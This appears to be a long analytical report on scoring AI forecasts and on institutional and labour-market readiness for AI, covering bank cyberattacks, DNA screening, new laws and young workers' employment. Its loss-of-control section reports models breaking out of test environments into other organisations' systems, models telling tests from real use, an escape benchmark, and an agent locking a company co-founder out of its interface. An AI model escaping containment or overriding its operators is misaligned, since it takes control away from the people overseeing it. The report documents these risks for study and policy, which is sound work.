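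This makes it hard to say how wrong the panel was. Suppose a panelist in 2025 gave a good proof a 40% chance of appearing by the end of 2028, and gave Clay a 50% chance of then accepting it by 2030. Her forecast would have been 20%. She should now raise it to about 50%, because she knows the proof exists but has learned nothing new about Clay. Another panelist might have ignored Clay's rules and meant that AI had only a 20% chance of finding a proof by 2030. His forecast would have been the same as hers, but the proof would have surprised him far more.

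### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually score such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
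|---|---|---|
| 20% (the panel's median, rounded) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Under this rule, people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance, and reports 20%, has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she reports 0% to sound sceptical, or 40% to sound alert, her expected score worsens to 0.20.

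But the score applies to the question as written, which may differ from what readers care about. LEAP also asked for the probability by 2027, and Mayland gave 2%, because Clay's two-year wait meant that somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He will almost certainly score 0.0004, which is close to perfect. A panelist who gave 60% because she foresaw that AI would prove a famous theorem in 2026 will score 0.36, far worse than Mayland, even though she understood the technology better.

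### One event, and the ones people remember

A single result would be weak evidence about the panel's accuracy, even if the wording were perfect. If a panel gives a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated events, and 20% is exactly right for all of them, there is an 89% chance that at least one will happen. A critic looking for one such event to present as a failure will therefore nearly always find one. If five or more of the ten happened, the critic would have a real case, because there would be only about a 3% chance of that if the forecasts were right.

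LEAP's questions are closely related, though. If models in general improve faster than expected, the panel's forecasts will be too low on programming, mathematics and time horizons together, so three such misses amount to little more than one large one. They are still good evidence that the panel underestimates the general pace of improvement. Experts and superforecasters have now underestimated benchmark progress in several separate studies, so the results they currently forecast for benchmarks and mathematics will probably come sooner than they expect. It is much less clear how far this applies to the panel's median of 2050 for AGI, since the same people may be overestimating how fast companies will adopt AI.

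Public memory is a worse guide to forecasters' accuracy than ten questions chosen in advance. Suppose 200 people each make a bold prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true. About ten will be right, and journalists will introduce those ten as the people who saw it coming. Sceptics remember the failures instead, which is why Hinton's prediction about radiologists comes up so often in arguments about AI and jobs. People rarely remember forecasts that were too slow. If someone said in 2020 that no machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis for fifty years, they probably said it in passing and nobody wrote it down.

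Most people who warn about AI don't publish a list of their predictions, so their record consists of whichever remarks their admirers or critics have kept. LEAP and Rodney Brooks correct for this selection by keeping written lists made in advance. Brooks grades his predictions about robots every January.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Warnings are also hard to score because the person giving one usually hopes to prevent the event. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance of a serious accident within a year if laboratories carry on as before, and a 5% chance if they add a particular safeguard. She warns them, they add it, and no serious accident happens that year. Her 40% forecast scores 0.16, while a colleague who said 5% from the start scores 0.0025. He looks like the better forecaster, although he may have agreed with her about both risks and simply expected the laboratories to add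 the safeguard.

She could have protected her record by publishing both figures, 5% if the laboratories acted and 40% if they didn't, along with the chance that they would act. With a 70% chance of action, her overall forecast would have been 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. That forecast could be scored whether or not the laboratories acted, and they could compare the two conditional figures to see how much difference the safeguard would make.

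Predictions can also help bring about what they describe. OpenAI writes that it began its work on the Millennium problems on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two of them. The rumours seem to have been wrong, since they were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who at that point had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Five days after starting, OpenAI had a checked proof. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes was going to be solved. Company heads who tell each other that superintelligence is near may speed up its development in the same way.

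When a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. The best-known example is the year 2000 bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and very little went wrong. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary, although these countries benefited from software that others had repaired.

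When a predicted harm does not occur, the claim that the warning prevented it needs evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action could have made the difference. Hinton cannot make this claim, because hospitals trained more radiologists after his warning. Amodei may need to make it in September 2027 if no swarm of agents has seized a large part of the internet by then. It would be convincing if outside evaluators had found a model able and inclined to try, and Anthropic or a competitor had retrained it before release. If evaluators had found no such model, it would be more likely that he had overestimated the danger or expected it too soon.

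## Whether governments and institutions are prepared

Many warnings include the claim that society is unprepared, which is too general to check. A bank with good backups may be ready for a cyberattack but not for a pandemic, and a small-town water company may be ready for neither. Preparedness means having a working safeguard in place before a hazard arrives, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify the hazard, the people to be protected, how well the safeguard must work and by when.

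*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes a target of this kind for companies that sell synthetic DNA. By 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both their orders and their customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Anyone can then check whether the industry is ready by counting the suppliers and running the tests. Pachocki's worry that no one is prepared for a rapid rise in machine intelligence includes no deadline, threshold or test, so no evidence could settle it.

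### How ready people feel

Some surveys of readiness measure opinion. *Whose readiness counts?* (Wang, 2026) surveyed 982 adults on the platform Prolific in June 2026 about 17 uses and problems of AI and robotics, from robot chefs to quality control of batteries. Respondents rated the community's preparedness and resources for each on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Average scores ranged from 2.36 for robot spa therapists to 3.64 for smart travel. Of the five subject groups, manufacturing had the highest average, at 3.33, and hospitality the lowest, at 2.86. Cyber security averaged 3.09.

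The scores are respondents' own ratings, not the results of factory inspections or test attacks on networks. The survey didn't specify which community it meant, so one respondent may have thought of their town and another of the whole country. Wang attributes 33% of the variation in scores to some people generally giving higher scores than others, and only 7% to differences between the 17 subjects. The other 60% combines people's individual views on specific subjects with random error, which can't be separated because each person rated each subject only once.

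Ratings varied widely with respondents' backgrounds. Computer scientists rated manufacturing 0.55 points higher than people without a technical background, a larger gap than the 0.47 points between the highest and lowest group averages. Engineers, who might be expected to know factories better, gave almost the same ratings as the non-technical group. A country that polled mostly computer scientists could therefore look better prepared than one with identical defences that polled the general public.

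Experts also disagree when they aren't asked about a specific hazard. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure*, 386 experts predicted how resilient people will be once AI plays a much larger part in their lives. Of these, 45% expected little or no resilience, while about half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient. Most of the experts want institutions to build resilience, for example through independent audits and a right to contest decisions made by AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer expects people to cope as they did with earlier technologies. Almost any evidence is compatible with both views until somebody specifies the problem that people will have to cope with.

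### Cyberattacks

Five intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI was making cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to stop, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026). Banks are a demanding test of that claim because they spend heavily on security and regulators inspect them.

AI's role in the autumn's bank incidents is often unclear. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks. The same month, American banks found unvetted agents in customers' accounts (Hale, 2026, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*). An unvetted agent is not necessarily criminal, since a customer may have given an assistant the password. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Axios as saying that AI is moving faster than financial institutions can respond. It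 also lists an attack on refrigeration systems in France, but says only that agents may have helped with it.

Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026) describes thefts of customer data at the French bank BRED, two Singapore investment firms and the American lender Best Egg. It presents them as part of a growing AI threat but does not say that any of the attackers used AI. It also cites 1,598 accounts at an Australian bank that shared the password 123456 in 2023, a weakness that attackers could exploit without AI.

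Whether BRED was prepared depends on the standard. The bank failed to keep customers' personal data and account numbers confidential in the attack on 1 December. It then shut down its online services and began to restore them on 3 December, which would meet a three-day recovery target but not a one-day target.

AI makes slow detection more dangerous. Two specialists quoted by Khaleej Times cite an FBI notice that some intruders using an AI tool gained high-level access in under three hours. If a security team reviews its alerts every eight hours and an attack begins at a random moment, the chance that the team looks within three hours is 3/8, or about 38%. Reviewing alerts every four hours raises the chance to 75%. A bank that had enough security staff when break-ins took days may therefore have too few now.

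The best evidence on banks' defences comes from supervisors. The US Federal Reserve and two other American regulators are asking banks what limits they set on AI agents and how they would shut them down, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A fuller Bulgarian version, Vesti.bg's *Страх от ИИ удар по банките* (2026), adds that the US regulators were still gathering information and had imposed no specific requirements. The European Central Bank had given banks until the end of October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, and one source said that some banks still had significant gaps.

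The source is anonymous, but the statement is more informative than a general warning because it is about a named hazard and a known group of banks. A written plan would not close those gaps. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems fully independent of their main technology. These systems are expensive, and a bank will know that one works only after using it to restore services in a drill.

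Defenders can use AI too. Microsoft researchers reported in December that they had used it to find 266 previously unknown software flaws, all of which now have patches. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But a patch protects only those who install it, and access to the best tools is uneven. European banks complained this year that they had limited access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

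Smaller organisations are further behind. In September the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a survey of 111 national-security practitioners. Many worried about defenders with few resources, such as water systems, rural power companies and town governments. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who wants a programme to give these defenders access to AI security tools. Without one, large banks could become better protected while the utilities they rely on stayed exposed.

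### Biological misuse

DNA screening has the clearest standards of any safeguard against biological misuse. Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from suppliers, who can check both the requested sequence and the customer before filling the order. Some laboratories also make DNA on site with benchtop machines.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through approved software, and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test both the software and the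 suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable but incomplete, because it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, since they sell both to customers the rules cover and to those they don't. But a rule that covers 95% of orders may miss most of the dangerous ones, because people who want to avoid screening can choose a supplier outside the scheme. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) had already called for mandatory screening, and bills in both chambers of Congress could extend the rules to all buyers.

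Biosecurity researchers quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, welcome the policy but find other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers are encouraged to take old machines back, but they don't have to. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology regards the 50-nucleotide threshold as a gap. Drew Endy of Stanford University sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new work. The policy is also American, though Hopkins argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that foreign suppliers may adopt the same checks to sell to American laboratories.

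Even meeting the 2030 targets would leave a gap. If exactly 80% of suppliers screen orders, and 90% of those recognise a dangerous sequence, 72% of suppliers would stop the order, but a determined buyer would need only one of the other 28%. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

The screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025 researchers reported that it could miss some protein sequences that AI had redesigned, although they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The software improved within months because researchers looked for the flaw and told the companies, and that work needs continued funding.

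How urgent this is depends partly on how much AI helps people who lack laboratory skills. The Homeland Security Newswire digest *Our Picks* summarises an analysis of a 2025 experiment in which chatbots did not make novices better at laboratory work. The analysis, by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice. This is reassuring about the chatbots of 2025, but better models could fix the problem. The same digest mentions a biodefence commission's finding that the United States is not fully ready to work out who was responsible for a biological attack.

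Screening is also only one layer of defence. American border agents can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols to identify it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help against a natural pandemic too. The United States therefore has a partial safeguard against biological misuse, with a set date, and its main gaps are known.

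### Loss of control

To prevent loss of control, a laboratory needs to keep its models inside their test environments, notice when one gets out, and be able to stop it. In 2026, four leading companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates.

| Company | Disclosed | Organisations breached | How the breach came to light |
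|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | One (Hugging Face) | Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week earlier |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | One | Not given; Meta blamed a wrongly configured test |
| Google | 18 September | Three, in May | The Wall Street Journal had made an inquiry |

That makes eight organisations, and KTVU mentions no deaths or lasting damage at any of them. The incidents show that containment failed at four companies with large security teams, and that the companies did not always detect or disclose the failure promptly. Google disclosed its failure about four months after the event. The incidents do not show that people are about to permanently lose control of AI.

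Companies run agents in very large numbers, so even a low breach rate can produce many breaches. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, its rate was one in 47,000, and ten million runs at that rate would produce more than 200 breaches. A containment standard therefore has to specify both the failure rate it allows and the number of runs it covers.

Another weak point is identifying who runs an agent, and therefore whom to ask to switch it off. In late September, agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. The evaluator Transluce said their tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to OpenAI, but it would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

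The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, appeared in February, before these disclosures. It judged that AI systems then lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also warned that testing before release had become harder because models were increasingly able to tell a test from real use. The summer's incidents are compatible with the judgement about loss of control, but they make the warning about testing more worrying because several happened during tests.

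Laboratories have begun to measure the risk of AI agents escaping human control. In November Anthropic published Siren, which tests whether agents will try to escape from any of 26 closed environments and what makes escape more likely, as Mowshowitz notes in his Thanksgiving roundup. He also quotes a founder who wrote that an agent running on OpenAI's new Astra 6.2 had taken over his company's group of agents and locked his co-founder out of the main interface. The damage was trivial, but the company had no reliable way to keep a person in charge. Even if a laboratory's agents passed Siren, its customers might still lose control of their agents.

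### What practitioners and risk experts expect

The IST survey gives some idea of how people in government see these hazards. Its respondents include former under-secretaries, retired generals and serving officials, and 93% have worked on AI policy. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Most expect AGI-like systems within a few years.

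Mariami Tkeshelashvili of IST reported that over half of respondents put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control "at or above" the level they consider acceptable. That phrase combines people who find the risk too high with people who find it just tolerable. For example, if 55% gave one of these answers and 20% chose "at", 35% would find the risk unacceptable. The figure shows that concern is wide, but not that a majority wants to slow AI down.

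On biological weapons, 70% of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk, and 33% said that it will within two to three years. The shares add up to 103%, so either some respondents gave both answers or one of the figures is slightly off. Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins, who contributed to the survey, was surprised by the level of agreement. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Estimating the risk requires knowledge from both security officials, who may know more about hostile intentions, and laboratory scientists, who know more about how often experiments fail.

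Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 types of risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest figure, 21.5%. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

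"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion. The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added up. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If the risks were largely different descriptions of the same few events, the chance could be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

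The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to the risks, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing them. The people harmed by a missing safeguard would therefore mostly not be the ones who decide whether to pay for it. Governments often pass laws to address this problem, and several are coming.

### Laws beside a forecast for 2027

AI Futures expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The table compares the dates when new rules take effect with 1 July 2027, a working date for that event.

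| Rule | Takes effect | Relative to 1 July 2027 | Would it address automated AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 6 months before | Partly: large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| US DNA-screening policy | October 2027 | 3 months after | No, but it could limit one misuse of the resulting systems |
| EU high-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 5 months after | No |
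| Illinois audits | 2028 | At least 6 months after | Partly: an auditor could check whether a developer follows its safety plan |
| EU high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 13 months after | No |

Only the New York law takes effect before the working date, and it relies on disclosure. It could have made some of this year's break-ins public sooner, if they met its definition of a safety incident. But a company that published its plan and reported its incidents could still hand its research over to AI.

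The EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply, and they would not address the hazard of automated research if they did. They cover the use of AI in particular jobs and products, whereas automated research takes place inside a laboratory, possibly months before anything reaches a customer. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant. Since August 2025, they have required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice.

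Amodei's proposed law is aimed at this hazard. It would require developers to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. According to Mathur, the proposal also includes limits on recursive self-improvement. It has no effective date yet.

A law can still be worth having even if it might take effect too late. Suppose an official gives the superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. A safeguard that starts on 1 January 2028 has a 40% chance of being in time. Starting on 1 October 2027 raises that to 55%, and each further three months saved in 2027 adds another 15 percentage points. If HLMI arrives in 2042, the date from the AI Impacts survey, all these laws would come well over a decade before it, and lawmakers would have time to correct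 them.

### Pauses, promises and learning from shocks

Companies can act faster than legislatures. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company also paused general releases of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

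A six-week delay matters when the leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart, but it is a small part of a year. If Anthropic otherwise progresses at twice its old pace, as METR estimates, a year with a complete six-week standstill would still yield roughly 1.8 years of progress at the old pace. The actual loss will be smaller, because other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more if models begin to follow one another quickly, since it would lengthen a two-month cycle by nearly a quarter but double a two-week cycle.

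The delay is evidence that companies can slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not penalize the delay at first. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, though it released Astra 6.2 about two months later. These decisions gave the companies more time, but outsiders still need to know how they used it. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can gain access to a laboratory, though its redactions show that the public may learn only part of what they find.

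Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on each board. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Its value as a safeguard will depend on whether auditors publish failures and whether a board ever stops a project because of one. OpenAI has released data on how its models' ability to predict text improved during training, and proposed that other laboratories do the same to create a common measure for pacing development. The employees who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter had asked for such tools.

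People who are less worried can point out that institutions often adapt after a shock. The accord and many of the regulators' questions followed the summer's break-ins. But the history of DNA screening shows how long this can take. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a series of reactive steps that began after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. The national policy came 24 years later, 15 months after its deadline, and will take full effect 26 months after that deadline. At one doubling every four months, AI's time horizon would double six or seven times in those 26 months.

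Institutions adapted much faster where someone was already responsible for the work. Screening companies could fix their software in months because they already maintained it, and the European Central Bank could demand plans from banks because it already supervised them. No American regulator has comparable authority over what an AI laboratory does with an unreleased model. Creating one would require legislation, recruitment and then time to gain experience.

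Learning from shocks works if the first shocks are small and the response is ready before a large one. Amodei's estimate of when a swarm could take over the internet ranges from March to September 2027, about eight to 14 months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Laboratories can retrain models and banks can test their backups in that time. If Congress spent as long on a new regulator as the White House spent on DNA screening, the regulator would open in 2028 at the earliest.

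## Whether workers and the economy are prepared

In a Pew Research survey that Fortune (2026) reported in August, 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, and 5% expected it to add jobs. Governments have more experience with unemployment than with engineered pathogens or escaped AI agents, because they have counted and insured the unemployed for generations. Whether they are ready depends mainly on how many people lose work and how quickly.

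### What the predictions would require

Dario Amodei gave the best-known figures in May 2025. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The same article described a common view that companies would switch to AI agents "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year" (2026).

In November 2026 the American labour force was 170.5 million people, of whom about 6.9 million were unemployed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. At 10% unemployment, 17 million people would be out of work, about ten million more. Reaching that level by May 2030 would require unemployment to rise by roughly 240,000 people a month. It has risen this quickly in a recession before, when the American rate went from 5% to 10% between December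 2007 and October 2009. The prediction could still come true, but the totals show no sign of it yet.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why*, recounts how Amodei's emphasis has also shifted. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a more testable prediction in July. He does not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

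Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in December 2025 that AI would gain the ability in 2026 to replace many jobs beyond those in call centres. Low unemployment does not refute this prediction, because it is about what AI will be able to do. In an August 2026 essay, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that he expects many jobs to disappear forever, beginning with work such as customer support, software engineering and paralegal work. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as saying, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era."

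### The national figures

American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the rate fell partly because people left the labour force, which was about 1.04 million smaller than a year before.

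The unemployment rate could understate the damage because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If all 1.04 million had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, the rate would have been 4.6%. Adding the 5.5 million people outside the labour force who told the government they wanted a job gives 7%. That is still well below 10%, and it includes many people who would have been out of work without AI. Economists attribute much of the labour force's shrinkage to retirement and tighter immigration.

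AI also creates some jobs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) credits the boom in AI investment with boosting blue-collar hiring, and factories added 13,000 jobs in November. Financial companies, which employ many office workers, have cut 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. That is between 1% and 2% of the sector. The losses cover the period since Amodei's prediction, but higher interest rates and ordinary cost-cutting could produce a fall of that size.

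### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of trouble comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at American firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

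Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Firms opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of requests to Claude to compare occupations by how people use AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but showed no such pattern where they mostly work on tasks together with the model. One possible reason for the decline is that AI has learned what textbooks teach, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, but not what people learn from years of practice.

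Not every company fits this explanation. The head of Bartesian, which makes cocktail machines, told the Associated Press that AI tools let him employ fewer senior executives and more junior staff to manage the tools. Senior executives have gone from half his staff to a tenth in five years.

The 19% is a gap between young people's employment in exposed jobs and in other jobs, not a share of jobs lost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and then ten who would have joined the first group join the second instead. The groups now have 90 and 110 members, a gap of 18%, although everyone is still employed. In the real data, total employment for this age group fell by 1.9%, while it grew for every older group. Young people did lose ground, but by much less than 19%. Those who found other work may still earn less for years, such as a graduate who wanted to write software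 but became a home health aide.

Even at face value, the trend falls short of Amodei's prediction that half of all entry-level office jobs will disappear. The gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months, and at that rate it would reach about 36% in May 2030. For his prediction to come true, the decline would have to speed up, which better AI agents could cause.

### How a large loss disappears in the total

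A change in one group's employment affects total employment in proportion to the group's share of all workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reports that workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022. About 57% of them were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, so young workers in exposed jobs made up about 4.2% of the total. An 11% fall in their employment lowers total employment by less than half a percent. If the loss is instead measured against their peers' growth, it is 21 percentage points, and the effect on total employment is about 0.9%.

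Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% over the same period, so a loss of this size is hard to see. If every missing young worker were unemployed and looking for a job, the unemployment rate would be about one percentage point higher. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of these workers found other work or stayed in education, and because AI-exposed jobs make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the economy.

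This also explains how McCrory can report no significant effect on the labour market while agreeing that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has weakened. He compared unemployment across occupations and found that it had not worsened more in those where people use Claude to automate many tasks. Graduates who haven't found a job often have no previous occupation to be counted under, so that comparison would leave out the people most affected.

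### Whether AI is the cause

Critics of the Canaries study have a strong argument from timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise too early for generative AI to have caused it. The paper also finds that exposed workers lost much of their usual advantage as interest rates rose, and that a policy rate of 5% would account for most of that loss. Software companies, for example, hired heavily when borrowing was cheap and stopped when it became expensive.

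Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change | Range |
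|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, which has continued to widen long after rates peaked. Controlling for education halves it. With all three factors held constant, the data are compatible with no effect and also with one as large as the original estimate.

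The meaning of the education result depends on how AI replaces people. If something else has hurt graduates, such as an oversupply of them, the smaller figure is nearer the truth. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, comparing only jobs with similar numbers of graduates removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. The researchers also found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second reading.

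Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, which makes the earliest effects hard to attribute to it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found early-career declines that had little to do with whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Either AI isn't the main cause, or employers are hiring less because of what they expect it to do, before they have used it much.

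The Canaries paper doesn't claim to show causation. In an earlier update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 when the fullest set of controls was used, and the dashboard attributes the earlier part of the decline mostly to other causes. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, and its share is probably growing.

### The case for slow adoption

If AI takes decades to spread, governments will have time to respond to the losses as they appear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay from April 2025. Their argument has roughly five premises:

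1. AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory invents it. Between the two, somebody has to build products, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work.
2. People, companies and laws limit the speed of those later stages. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rebuilt them around many small motors instead of one steam engine, which took about forty years.
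3. Where mistakes are costly, adoption is slower still. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.
4. Test scores overstate how useful AI is. Passing the bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer.
5. As AI takes over tasks, people will move to specifying, checking and supervising its work, so jobs will change more than they disappear.

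Adoption figures fit the second premise fairly well. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, most firms will use AI by early 2031. Adoption of new technologies often speeds up after a slow start. If the odds of a firm using AI instead grow by a constant percentage each month, most firms will use it by late 2029.

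But the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work it could affect. A bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that automates its claims department. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers had adopted AI, more than twice the share of firms. The gap is probably because large firms use AI more and employees often use it without their employer's involvement.

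Gates rejects the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of his essay, he writes that the move from farms to offices took several generations and created new jobs that needed human thinking, which AI can now replace. Companies can also run software on computers they already own, without rebuilding a factory.

The dispute depends on the second premise. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent might do some of the reorganising needed to put it to use, such as writing the connecting software, drafting the new procedures and training the staff. If agents can do most of this work, the forty-year precedent is a much weaker guide to AI adoption. A start-up built around agents could also take customers from an older company that never reorganises. The figures from OpenAI and Google, where agents handle only short tasks reliably, suggest that agents can't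 yet do most of the reorganising unaided. Liability, licensing and public trust would slow adoption in any case.

Even so, adoption can be slow on average but fast in a few jobs. If 90% of call centres switched to AI in two years, the national figures would hardly change, but customer service staff would have had only two years to prepare.

### When cheaper work creates more jobs

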